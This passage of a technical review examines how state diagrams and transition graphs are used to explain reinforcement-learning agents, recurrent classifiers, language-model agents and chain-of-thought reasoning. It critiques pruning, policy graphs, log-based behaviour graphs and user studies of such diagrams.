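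Such a map doesn't show whether the choice matters for the score. They tested this with functional pruning, which removes one branch at a time, starting with the rarest, and sends the agent down the most frequent branch instead. If the score holds up, the branch stays out. They compare an unnecessary decision to a driver choosing between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is an even number. The temperature determines the route but doesn't affect the quality of the trip.

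One Pong policy was reduced to a single decision point, which it reached once per round. The frames there were almost identical, differing because the ball starts even and odd rounds in slightly different places. The attention map suggested a tactic, since it highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, but the policy still got the maximum score of 21 after pruning removed all but one branch.

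These are the results for all ten tasks, with the smaller of the two code sizes the researchers tried. The last three rows are control tasks, which have random elements:

| Task | States | Decision points | Left after pruning | States in minimal machine | Decision points in minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
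| MsPacman | 728 | 43 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| SeaQuest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 | 41 |

The Boxing and Pong rows are the best evidence that a smaller graph can be misleading. The unminimised machines have no decision points, so each follows a fixed path, but in the minimal versions the next state depends on the observation in every state. After pruning, all seven Atari policies were fixed sequences of actions, with no loss of score. The same happened with policies trained by a second algorithm.

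This complicates the earlier finding that a Pong policy ignores its past. The two papers describe separately trained policies, so both descriptions may be right. But if a game has no randomness and no frame ever recurs, the current frame and the number of steps so far each identify the moment, so either is enough to determine the action. We can't tell from a machine extracted from such games which of the two the network uses.

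The pruning result has a similar limit. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic game has a fixed sequence of actions that works, but note that a network doesn't have to learn one. Their experiments show that the branches the networks learned added nothing to the score in these games, but don't show that a network would ignore a ball in an unexpected place.

In two of the control tasks, the pruned machines had decision points that a reader can interpret. In CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a cart, the machine mostly alternates between pushing left and right, switching according to the pole's velocity and angle. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link arm, it applies torque in one direction until the lower link can rise no further, then reverses, which builds momentum. The minimal Acrobot machine has three states and the pruned one has four,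 but despite several attempts, the researchers could not work out how the policy operates from the minimal machine.

Lunar Lander had no concise description of any kind. Its minimal machine scored lower than the unminimised one, 165 against 180, and with the larger code the scores were 147 and 205. Equivalent machines should do equally well apart from chance, so the blanks in the table may have affected the scores. When the researchers added randomness to the Atari games, different runs passed through mostly different states, and the graphs were no longer easy to analyse. The researchers couldn't tell whether their method had failed or the networks had stored many separate action sequences.

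### Grouping situations by action and value

These methods require a recurrent network with an accessible memory. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced abstract policy graphs, which require only the agent's actions, a record of transitions and a value function. The value function estimates the future reward from each situation, and agents usually learn one along with the policy.

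The method describes each situation by yes-or-no features. It first groups together all situations in which the agent takes the same action. For each feature in each group, it then calculates

(q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁),

where *p₀* and *p₁* are the shares of the group without and with the feature, and *q₀* and *q₁* are the average values of those two parts. The group with the largest result, ignoring the sign, splits on that feature, and this repeats until no result exceeds a limit ε. Suppose half of a group has some feature, and the average value is −4 with it and −8 without it. The result is 4 × 0.5 = 2 in size, so with ε = 1 the group splits.

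This rule could separate "waiting for the ball" from "ball lost" if a feature records the ball's position and the penalty for the miss is still to come. It keeps together situations with the same action and prospects, even if they look quite different to a reader.

Each arrow shows how often the agent moves from one group to another, averaged over the first group's members, so forecasts several steps ahead can go wrong unless the merge is exact. Topin and Veloso measured this on an invented manufacturing task, in which making one item may use up others. The graph always predicted the agent's later actions correctly when the task had no randomness. When randomness was added, accuracy fell gradually as the predictions reached further ahead. As the number of situations rose from 32 to about a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. However, the policies and values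 came from an exact solution of the task. A neural network's value estimates contain errors, which might lead to worse groups.

### Graphs that attribute intentions

Policy graphs don't need a value function. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) built theirs by watching agents play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. A person chooses which features describe a situation, such as what the agent is holding, the state of each pot and the next move towards the nearest onion, and all situations with the same description share a node. Counting the observed transitions then gives the probability that the agent at node *s* takes action *a* and ends up at node *s′*.

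Next, the reader guesses what the agent might want. Each guess, called a desire, consists of a set of nodes and an action. For delivering soup, the nodes are those where the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, and the action is "interact". The intention *I(s)* is the probability that the agent, starting from node *s*, will fulfil the desire, added up over all paths through the graph. The reader attributes the intention to a node only if *I(s)* reaches a chosen commitment threshold *C*.

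Let *P(s)* be the share of time the agent spends at node *s*. With all sums over the nodes that reach the threshold, the two measures are

interpretability = Σ P(s)

reliability = Σ P(s) I(s) / Σ P(s).

Interpretability is the share of time for which the graph offers a reason for what the agent is doing, and reliability is the chance that the stated intention will be fulfilled. Take an agent that spends 20%, 30% and 50% of its time at three nodes with intentions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2:

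| Threshold | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

With a lower threshold, the graph explains more of the behaviour, but more of the explanations are wrong. Reliability can't fall below the threshold, so it means little by itself. In one kitchen, even an agent that acted at random scored high on reliability, because a few nodes led to a fulfilled desire whatever the agent did. The agent spent less than 0.1% of its time at those nodes.

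With a threshold of 0.5, one trained agent had an interpretability of 77% and a reliability of 91%. Its partner couldn't reach the pots or the serving counter, so the guessed desires explained none of the partner's behaviour. These figures are calculated from the graph's probabilities, so any abstraction error affects them.

The size of the graph involves a similar trade-off. A detailed description produces many nodes with few observations each, which makes the probabilities less certain and the graph harder to read. A short description can leave out something the agent responds to. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this by letting a substitute choose its actions from the graph's probabilities. In one kitchen, a substitute with the shortest description lost 61 of the original pair's 251 points, while one that also took account of what the partner held and where it stood lost 7. In another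 kitchen, the substitute lost all 108 points until the description included the partner's position. (The paper's table gives these losses as negative numbers, although its formula would make them positive.)

Two graphs of the same size can also differ in quality, and a common measure may rank the worse one higher. In an example from the paper, an agent at a traffic light gets a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. On red it goes left, down or right at random, on yellow it always goes left, and on green it always goes up. Suppose the light is red 50% of the time, yellow 45% and green 5%. One two-node graph merges red with yellow, and another merges yellow with green.

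Entropy measures how uncertain the agent's next action is once the node is known. By the paper's formula, it is 1.22 bits for the first graph and 1.03 for the second. (The paper prints 0.89 and 0.71, which gives the same order.) The second graph scores better because green is rare, but green is the only light at which the agent can earn a reward. A substitute that followed the first graph would earn every reward, while one that followed the second would miss nine out of ten, because in that graph the agent goes up only 10% of the time at "yellow or green".

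*SIA* (2026) draws policy graphs for agents that control communication networks, with a node for each type of action. It reports that one of these graphs exposed a flaw in the reward design of an agent meant to favour the users with the best channel quality.

### Situations the agent never visited

All these graphs come from recorded behaviour, so they may fail in situations missing from the recordings. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to any substitute policy learned from examples. In Breakout, for example, a player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the machine never does, and the game times out. Few recorded steps showed this situation, though half the possible score depended on it.

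One way to deal with missing situations is to record more varied behaviour, as Koul and colleagues did with random actions, but the Breakout machine still failed. Another is to group situations by rules that also apply to new ones. When Topin and Veloso gave their method only 10% of the situations in the manufacturing task, it was still right over 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered to the agent. Because the sample began from random starting points, this is good evidence that the method can handle situations missing by chance, but weaker evidence that it can handle those a trained agent systematically avoids.

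A missing node can at least show that a graph doesn't explain what an agent does in a given situation. In one Overcooked run, an agent holding soup stood beside the serving counter, with an onion on the counter in front of it. This situation had no node in the graph. The agent then got stuck, alternately turning and trying to interact with the onion. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had never encountered this situation in training either.

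### Acting like a machine without working like one

Milani and colleagues also object that an agent may act as if it followed the extracted machine while working differently inside. The inserted autoencoders partly address this, because the modified network's memory does pass through the codes. But the modified network scores lower in Breakout, so it differs from the original. The minimal machine's states also don't correspond one-to-one with the codes, since four states may stand for 380 codes.

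The objection is correct for graphs built from outside. An intention of 0.9 to deliver soup means that deliveries usually follow from that node, but this isn't evidence that the network stores a goal. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe guessing desires as anthropomorphism by the human observer, and they test the guesses against the recorded behaviour.

A stronger reply is to give the agent discrete states from the start. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work that trains a policy directly as a state machine, which people can then read and modify. *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents* (Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii, 2023) keeps a neural network but gives it an internal state with only a few possible values. The network chooses the next value based on the current one and the latest observation, and its action depends on the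 internal state and the observation.

They tested this on two small tasks. In one, the agent learns at the start whether the reward lies to the left or the right, and has to remember this until it reaches a fork. In the other, it listens at two doors, with a 15% chance of mishearing, and has to open the one without a tiger. They drew each graph from 10,000 runs, with a node for each pair of observation and internal state that occurred. The first graph showed that the agent used its two internal states to remember the side, and that it wasted a step at the start when the reward was on the right. The second showed that the agent opened a door only after hearing the tiger behind the other one at least twice in a row.

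The agent uses the internal states shown in these graphs, so the second objection doesn't apply. The first still applies, because the graphs omit every pair that the runs didn't reach. Nishimori and colleagues also acknowledge that an internal state with a fixed list of values limits the method to relatively simple tasks.

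## What do transition graphs of language-model agents and their reasoning show?

The agents in the last section played games with a short list of actions, so researchers could count the actions in their logs directly. An agent built on a language model writes free text and calls tools, and a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. To draw a graph of either, researchers must first decide what a step is and which steps count as the same.

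### From a log to a diagram

The usual procedure has five stages, and each can introduce an error:

| Stage | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the run into steps | one step per tool call, line or sentence | a step contains two activities, or one activity spans several steps |
| Label each step | "reading code", "checking a result" | the label is wrong or leaves out what matters |
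| Count the transitions | how often "checking" follows "reading" | the counts mix different tasks, or are too small |
| Drop rare arrows | keep probabilities of 0.15 or more | a rare but important move disappears |
| Draw the rest | show frequency as width, accuracy as colour | the arrows suggest a path that no single run took |

*MR-Align* (2025) shows that reasoning can be awkward to split into separate states. It uses 15 labels for passages of reasoning and allows a passage to have two. In a graph with one label per step, such a passage would lose one of its labels.

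Labels may come from a person, text patterns, clustering or, often, another language model. Wrong labels can create arrows for moves that never happen. Suppose an agent strictly alternates between reading and writing, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. In the graph built from the label counts, the arrow from "reading" to "writing" has probability 0.82, and a false loop from "reading" back to itself has probability 0.18. Removing arrows with probability below 0.15 would leave this loop in the graph.

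The same errors make the agent seem to remember more than it does. After the labels "writing, reading", the next label is "writing" 89% of the time. After "reading, reading", it is "writing" only 50% of the time, because one of those two labels must be wrong and nobody can tell which.

### Four agents that check code

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for analysing agent logs and tries it on four agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each agent examined the same 2,737 warnings from tools that scan source code for security flaws, and had to decide which flaws were real. According to the benchmark, 89% of the warnings were false alarms. In each run, an agent could take up to 20 steps to read files, search them, look up symbols and consult a tool about vulnerability patterns. The agents produced 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps in total.

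Text patterns, not a language model, sorted the steps into 29 behaviours according to the tool, what the agent said it was doing, what it was looking at and how it justified its verdict. Dar also drew a graph of each agent with only eight behaviours. These graphs show arrows with a probability of at least 0.15, and highlight those whose probability is at least 0.12 higher for that agent than for the other three.

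The highlighted arrows show a recognisable pattern for each agent. Gemini 3 Pro alternates between locating code and reading code outside the flagged lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to make consecutive attempts to recover from an error, and often goes straight from the flagged code to a verdict. Claude and DeepSeek are much more likely than the Gemini models to look up a vulnerability pattern immediately before the verdict.

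The thresholds affect which transitions a reader can see. In a graph of eight behaviours, a behaviour that led to each of the other seven with probability 0.14 would have no outgoing arrows. The drawings with 29 behaviours instead keep transitions that occurred at least 80 times, plus the strongest arrow into and out of each behaviour. This rule favours common behaviours, since 80 transitions may be 2% of the exits from a common behaviour or 80% of the exits from a rare one.

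Rare transitions can still matter. Between 4% and 14% of verdicts came right after a failed read or search. After these failures, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the code vulnerable 38% of the time, compared with 47% to 50% otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro didn't adjust its verdicts.

Dar does not report how often the patterns assign the right label, but notes that a pattern meant to find claims that the input is safe also matches a sentence explaining that a safety function is inadequate. The nodes also depend on the labelling method and are not the agent's own states. When Dar instead clustered each tool's steps by the meaning of their text, the groups reflected the subject of the code, such as web forms or database queries, rather than what the agent was doing.

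Even with perfect labels, a graph of an agent's behaviour partly reflects the tasks it was given. Dar compared the mixes of behaviours in pairs of runs, on a scale where identical mixes score 1. Two models working on the same warning scored 0.58 on average, while one model working on two warnings scored 0.29. Models that reached opposite verdicts on a warning were only 0.022 less similar than models that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and consulted the same pattern but disagreed about whether the code was vulnerable, so a graph of their behaviour contains almost nothing that would explain the disagreement.

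The larger drawings also colour each behaviour by the accuracy of the runs that pass through it. A behaviour can score low without causing mistakes, and some may score low because the benchmark's labels are wrong. Of the 803 warnings from one software repository, the benchmark counts 5% as real flaws, but the agents called 58% vulnerable, and Dar found that the code they cited looked exploitable.

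The labels can still help people find faults they weren't looking for. In logs from everyday use, a cluster of failed searches showed that a tool was treating valid search patterns as having no match. The agents had worked around the fault and often finished their tasks, so their success rate didn't reveal it.

### How much the current behaviour says about the next

Dar also used entropy to measure how much a first-order graph leaves out. If the next behaviour has probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, the entropy in bits is

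H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Uncertainty about the next behaviour would be 3 bits with eight equally likely behaviours and 4.86 bits with 29. On held-out runs, it was about 4.2 bits given only how common each behaviour was, and about 3.3 bits given the current behaviour as well. These figures must refer to the 29 behaviours, since eight can't produce more than 3 bits. Adding the previous behaviour reduced the uncertainty by at most another 0.02 bits.

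This supports drawing arrows between single behaviours rather than between pairs of them. But knowing the current behaviour still leaves about four fifths of the uncertainty about the next one (3.3 of 4.2 bits). That is like narrowing the choice from about 18 equally likely options to about 10, so a reader who follows the arrows will often guess the next step wrong.

The remaining uncertainty doesn't mean the agents act at random. Their next step may depend on what a file contained, which the label "reading code" leaves out. It may also depend on a longer history, such as the number of failed searches so far, which a second-order test can miss.

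Limited data may also have made the 0.02 bits too low. With 29 behaviours there are 24,389 possible sequences of three, and the four agents together produced only about 66,000 such sequences, some of which Dar kept for testing. A second-order model estimated from so few examples may predict new runs poorly even if the agents' next behaviour depends on the previous two.

### Where phone and web agents fail

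An agent that operates phone apps or websites sees screens that look different but serve the same purpose. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) merges such screens into one state to find out where agents make mistakes. It treats two screens as the same state if both allow the same operation at the same point in a task. Two product pages with different layouts may therefore share a state, while a page for entering directions and a page showing the route are separate states even though they look alike.

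A model that reads both images and text does the merging in five stages:

1. It writes a caption for each screenshot.
2. It uses the task, captions and actions to turn each run into a chain of named states.
3. It merges the chains from all runs into one graph, without using the images.
4. It rewrites each chain with the names in the graph.
5. It assigns every screenshot to one of the graph's states.

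Zhang and colleagues built graphs for three Android apps and three websites, and mapped the failures of eight agents onto them. On average, the 20% of states with the most failures accounted for 60.4% of all failures (95% confidence interval 36.1% to 76.2%).

This concentration of failures is less striking than it sounds because the graphs have only 7 to 17 states, so a fifth of them is only one to four states. Busy states would also have more failures even if an agent were equally reliable everywhere. In two of the apps and one website, the busiest quarter of states received 52% of interactions on average. The failure rate at each state accounts for these differences in traffic, and it varied widely, both between states and between agents at the same state.

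The researchers checked the labels in several ways. People who reviewed the final assignments changed none for the CNN app and 5% for a recipe app, but 21% to 25% for Maps and the three websites. Five annotators also judged whether sample screenshots matched the descriptions of 71 states. Their raw agreement was 83.1%, and a score corrected for chance was 0.848. (Correcting for chance can't increase agreement, so the two figures must come from different calculations.)

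When the researchers deliberately corrupted 10% of the labels, the ranking of states by failures changed little, but reviewers found more than twice that error rate on four of the six tasks. Comparing the automatic graphs with the corrected ones gives more convincing evidence. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.99 for the apps and 0.94 for the websites, so the labelling errors probably don't determine which states look worst.

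To test whether these weak points matter, Zhang and colleagues had a second model suggest a short-term goal whenever an agent seemed to be at a state with a recorded error rate above 60%. This raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 percentage points on average, whereas giving suggestions at every state lowered it by 3.2 points.

The researchers had used the same runs to find the weak states and to test the suggestions, so they repeated the test on held-out runs. The gain was then 1.88 points across 36 combinations of agent and task, of which 17 improved, 16 stayed the same and 3 got worse. This is good evidence that the graph can locate places where help is useful, but weaker evidence that the particular states matter, because agents that got help everywhere also got more of it. A control with the same amount of help at other states would show whether the gain depends on where the help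 is given or how much is given.

### Graphs of written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a step-by-step solution in text, before they give an answer. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) treated each line of the chain as a step. They averaged a model's activations over each line and sorted the averages into 200 clusters, which became the nodes of their graphs. One cluster contained multiplications, another contained additions, and a third contained lines with "Wait", where the model reconsiders. Each question has its own graph, whose arrows connect the clusters in the order the model visited them.

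On three sets of maths problems, models that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 returned to earlier nodes more often than their base models did, with about five cycles per problem. The reasoning models' graphs also had larger diameters, meaning that the shortest path between the two nodes furthest apart was longer.

The link with accuracy rests on only four model sizes, tested on problems from the AIME 2024 competition. The largest model was the most accurate, and its graphs had the most cycles and the largest diameters. However, the second-largest was the only one whose graphs always contained a cycle, perhaps because it kept switching between languages. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that returning to earlier nodes improves the answers.

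Longer texts are also more likely to contain cycles by chance. If lines fell into 200 equally common clusters at random, a 20-line text would have a nearly 60% chance of leaving some cluster and later returning to it, and a 60-line text would almost always do so. Reasoning models write longer texts, so part of the difference may come from length rather than from how they reason.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) compared texts on the same question, which removes the effect of differences in question difficulty. They collected 16 texts from each of ten models for each of 498 maths and science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned every text into a graph whose nodes are reasoning steps, and marked the steps in abandoned attempts as failed. The failed-step fraction is the share of nodes marked as failed, so it is 0.25 if 4 of 16 nodes are failed.

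In all ten models, on both maths and science, texts with a lower failed-step fraction were more likely to reach the right answer. The fraction predicted correctness more consistently than the length of the text or the share of it that reviewed earlier work. However, *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) found that both too much and too little branching were associated with wrong answers.

Labelling error is harder to assess here. Claude's graph files were all valid, but they could still misdescribe the text. Feng and colleagues report 90% agreement with human labels, but for a different task, in which another model sorted passages into progress and review. Claude also saw whole texts, so it may have marked more steps as failed when it recognised that the answer was wrong. Feng and colleagues note that some texts with wrong answers contain no failed steps even though Claude had noticed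 the error. Claude's judgement of the answer therefore doesn't fully determine the marks, but it may still influence them.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, drew a Markov chain with only five nodes. Each node is a cluster of reasoning steps, which the researchers named after reading the steps in it. They used three small models and six sets of questions, and didn't relate the graphs to accuracy. In their main example, two clusters' names seem to be swapped. "Answer Synthesis" is described as comparing the options and usually comes third, while "Detailed Option Evaluation" is described as reaching a conclusion and usually comes last. A reader who saw only the names would get the order of the reasoning wrong.

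The early-to-late order of the clusters may come partly from the method. Yu and colleagues represent each step by adding up a matrix of activations over all the steps so far and taking the 64 largest eigenvalues of the sum. Adding another step can never reduce any of these eigenvalues, so they grow as the text gets longer. Clustering them will therefore tend to separate early steps from late ones, whatever the steps are about. So the fact that the arrows mostly lead from early clusters to late ones is weak evidence that the reasoning has distinct phases.

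Some theoretical work assumes a Markov chain instead of extracting one. In *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), the states are logical assertions. Easy steps connect assertions within dense clusters, and rare, hard steps lead from one cluster to another. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) uses states such as intermediate answers, and each step in a problem determines the probabilities of the next state. These models make it possible to prove results about reasoning, but a real transformer can use all the text so far, not only the current state. For this reason, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that treating errors in reasoning as moves in a Markov chain is an assumption.

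*SAT* (2026) imposes a state machine on the model. After each step, a controller estimates the difficulty and switches between states such as "fast" and "slow". Each state adds a control token to steer the next step. These states exist in the controller and don't show how the model reasons.

### Does changing a step change the answer?

Feng and colleagues ran two tests of whether failed steps cause wrong answers. In one, they had the models write 64 solutions to each problem and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction, which raised accuracy by up to 10% on problems from AIME 2025. The fraction is therefore useful for choosing between finished solutions, but this result is weak evidence about cause, because picking a solution doesn't change any of its steps.

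Feng and colleagues also removed failed branches from reasoning texts that had led to wrong answers, and the models then reached the right answer substantially more often. This experiment changes the reasoning steps themselves, and Feng and colleagues conclude that abandoned attempts bias the reasoning that follows. Measuring the size of this effect requires a comparison with the same texts continued with the failed branches left in, since a model that tries again will sometimes succeed anyway.

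In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested individual sentences. They chose ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences each. Another language model sorted these sentences into eight types, such as planning, calculation and checking.

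The effect of a sentence was measured by having the model continue the text 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then comparing the final answers. Continuations from before the sentence counted only if they replaced it with one of different meaning. Plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, changed the final answer more than calculations did.

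A different test gave a different ranking. When the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible, because an earlier plan may already have settled which calculation the model will do. One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Once the model has decided to count four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal ones, it will probably calculate 20 even if someone deletes that line. (The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three.)

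The arrows of a transition graph record how often one type of sentence follows another, not how much each step affects the answer. A frequent step may have little effect if the model would write it again if it were removed. A rare decision to backtrack may change the answer, but a drawing that omits rare arrows might leave it out.

### The text and the computation

A graph of written reasoning describes the text, which can be part of the computation because the model reads what it has written. For example, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write down each state of an automaton, so the text contained the states. But a sentence that looks like a check may not affect anything.

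To look for connections inside the model, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions for the following sentences changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 texts, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. A perfect match would be surprising, because resampling also captures indirect effects. But with agreement this weak, a map of influences drawn with one method may differ considerably from a map drawn with the other.

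Text can also omit what a graph's reader most wants to know, such as which verdict an agent is leaning towards. Dar used a decision model, which answers fixed questions with probabilities, to judge this for the code-checking agents 60% of the way through their runs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the text of 83% of the sampled runs showed no leaning yet, compared with 49% for Claude. A graph would put all these runs in an "undecided" node. Finding out whether the agent's model had already settled on a verdict internally would require probes or interventions on its activations.

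The nodes in Minegishi and colleagues' graphs are clusters of activations, but the clusters may reflect the topic or language of a line rather than a step in the computation. Swapping activations between clusters, as X did in small transformers, would test whether the model uses the clusters. Researchers can test written checks using only the text, by changing a number in an earlier line and seeing whether the model finds the error in its next "check".

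## Do people understand a model better when they are shown a state diagram?

Researchers can measure how well a graph agrees with a model without showing the graph to anyone, but to find out whether it helps people, they need to test readers on questions with checkable answers. The most useful questions require readers to predict what the model will do in a case they haven't seen. Asking readers how satisfied they are is easier, but it can give a different result.

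### Forty states for a text classifier

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *DEEPSEER*, built an interactive tool that shows a recurrent text classifier as a state diagram, and then tested the tool on people. DeepSeer makes the diagram in four steps:

1. It runs the network on the training texts and records the activation vector, which has 256 numbers, after each word.
2. It reduces each vector to the 20 combinations of those numbers that vary most.
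3. It sorts the reduced vectors into 40 clusters with a Gaussian mixture, which treats each cluster as a cloud of points and assigns every vector to the cloud that most probably produced it.
4. It draws a node for each cluster. The size shows how many texts visited the node, the colour shows which prediction usually goes with it, and the width of an arrow shows how often the network made that move.

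Users can click on a node to see the words and phrases that most often led to it. Other panels list common state sequences that change the prediction or occur only in misclassified texts, and let users search the texts. Users can also enter a sentence and see each word coloured by the prediction the network would make if the text ended there.

On test data, the 40-state model gave the same label as the network for 99.88% of comments in a toxicity task, 97.04% of Quora questions and 85.59% of news articles. Agreement changed little with more states and fell with fewer.

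The toxicity result is less impressive than it looks, because 92% of the training comments have the same label. None of the results appears to test the arrows. As with the automata of Dong and colleagues, the network must first process the text and produce the vectors.

Wang and colleagues recruited 28 graduate students with some background in machine learning. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, which scores the words in one text by their effect on the prediction. Each student spent up to 30 minutes exploring either the Quora network or the news network and wrote down what they had learned about it. They then had ten minutes to explain why the network had misclassified five texts.

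| Result | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights, all 14 students together | 53 | 21 |
| Reasonable explanations of the five errors, per student | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed for errors, per student | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed for errors, per student | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Mental demand, median out of 7 | 5 | 4 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and the two groups took about the same time. Five DeepSeer users and two LIME users noticed that the network tended to forget earlier words and suggested adding attention.

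### Was it the diagram that helped?

The students who had DeepSeer clearly did better, but the study can't show how much the state diagram contributed. LIME explains single predictions, so the students who used it were at a disadvantage when they had to describe the network's overall behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage. They had tried to run two older tools made for recurrent networks, but neither worked with their models.

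The LIME group could search the texts but had neither the diagram nor the list of state sequences, so the study compares two sets of features. Wang and colleagues suggest testing versions of DeepSeer with some features switched off, which would separate their effects.

The students' ratings suggest that the word-by-word predictions were more helpful than the diagram. All 14 DeepSeer users found the predictions useful, with a median rating of 7 out of 7. Eleven found the diagram useful, with a median of 6, and four found it at least slightly overwhelming. The network's output layer can produce the word-by-word predictions without a state graph, using the activation vector after each word.

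The results for the two networks also hint that DeepSeer users did not rely mainly on the graph. They gave an average of 4.3 reasonable explanations for each network, although the graph agreed with the Quora network 97% of the time and with the news network only 86% of the time. If they had relied mainly on the graph, they might have done worse on the news network. This evidence is weak because only about seven students used each combination of tool and network.

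One student explained an error by noting that "football" first led the network to predict sport, but that after "UK" it moved to a state for world news and got stuck there. This explanation relies on order and memory, which LIME's word scores can't express. However, the coloured words would show the same switch, so even this answer doesn't prove the student needed the diagram.

The marking may also have favoured DeepSeer. Two of the researchers wrote the answer key for the five errors by inspecting the network's hidden states and training data, and DeepSeer shows its users both. DeepSeer users often mentioned states in their answers about the network's behaviour, so the markers could often have told which tool a student had used. A test in which students predict the network's labels for new texts would avoid both problems, because the correct answers would be the labels the network actually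 gives.

Both networks in the study were GRUs. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the output of each transformer layer as a state. The arrows in such a diagram would lead from layer to layer instead of from word to word, so the study's results may not apply to transformers.

### Asking readers what robots will do

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) report in *CAPS* that people interpreted an agent's policy accurately 80% of the time with their policy graph, compared with 10% for the next best method. CAPS is a successor to the abstract policy graphs of Topin and Veloso. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, it also highlights the most important nodes and describes each node in a sentence. These sentences may have contributed as much to the 80% accuracy as the graph's arrows did.

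Graphs of this kind did less well in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), which studied teams of robots where each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. Twenty people tried two kinds of summary. One was a set of policy graphs, one per robot, showing the task sequences the robot had followed in 100 runs and highlighting the most likely. The other was a table of which robots do which tasks, with ordering rules such as "task A comes before task B".

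Participants were asked six questions with definite answers, such as whether one task must always come before another. On average, they got 4.25 right with the table and rules and 3.1 with the graphs. But their ratings of the two formats barely differed. They rated the table and rules significantly higher on only one of seven measures, completeness. Their ratings for understanding and trustworthiness were similar, even though they had been told their scores before rating.

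Boggess and colleagues point out that separate graphs can mislead readers about teamwork. Suppose that two robots follow one of three plans:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| rescues the victim | puts out the fire | 30% |
| rescues the victim | clears the road | 30% |
| puts out the fire | rescues the victim | 40% |

Rescuing the victim is the most likely task for both robot 1 (60%) and robot 2 (40%). If each robot's graph highlights its most likely task, the reader sees both robots rescuing the victim, which never happens. Each graph is correct about its own robot, but the two are misleading when read together.

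This result doesn't show that tables are better than diagrams, because the table listed the robots that shared a task, whereas readers of the graphs had to work this out. The researchers had built the summaries as diagrams of which tasks must precede others, then converted them to a table and rules for the study. Showing readers the original diagrams would have been a fairer test of format.

### Formulas as an alternative

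Temporal logic describes sequences with formulas instead of states and arrows. In linear temporal logic, or LTL, F means "at some point", G means "at every point" and X means "at the next point". The rule "no three 0s in a row" needs four states as a complete automaton, but as a formula it is

not F(0 and X(0 and X 0)).

In words, the string never contains three 0s in a row. Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, argue that LTL formulas are easier to understand than automata because a formula describes what a language is, while an automaton describes how to compute it. But LTL can't replace every automaton. It has no formula for parity, for example, which needs only a two-state diagram.

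Ghosh and Neider extracted formulas from recurrent networks and compared them with automata extracted by Mayr and Yovine's method. To keep the formulas short, they described the network's behaviour only on inputs that satisfied a condition chosen by the user. They tried 12 such conditions on a network trained on balanced parentheses. The formulas had at most eight parts, and for nine conditions they agreed with the network on every test string. For the other three, the search ran out of time and agreement averaged about 54%. The automata averaged at least 44 states for every condition.

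Ghosh and Neider's comparison involved no readers. They used size as a measure of how easy an explanation is to understand, and two of their results show why that is risky. In one case, the formula had about seven parts but agreed with the network on only 57% of test strings, while an automaton with about 44 states agreed on 99%. A reader who understood the formula perfectly could still be wrong about the network on nearly half the strings. In another case, no input could satisfy the condition, so the correct automaton had a single rejecting state, but the extraction method ran out of time and returned one with about 81 states. Part of the difference in size therefore comes from the extraction method, not the format.

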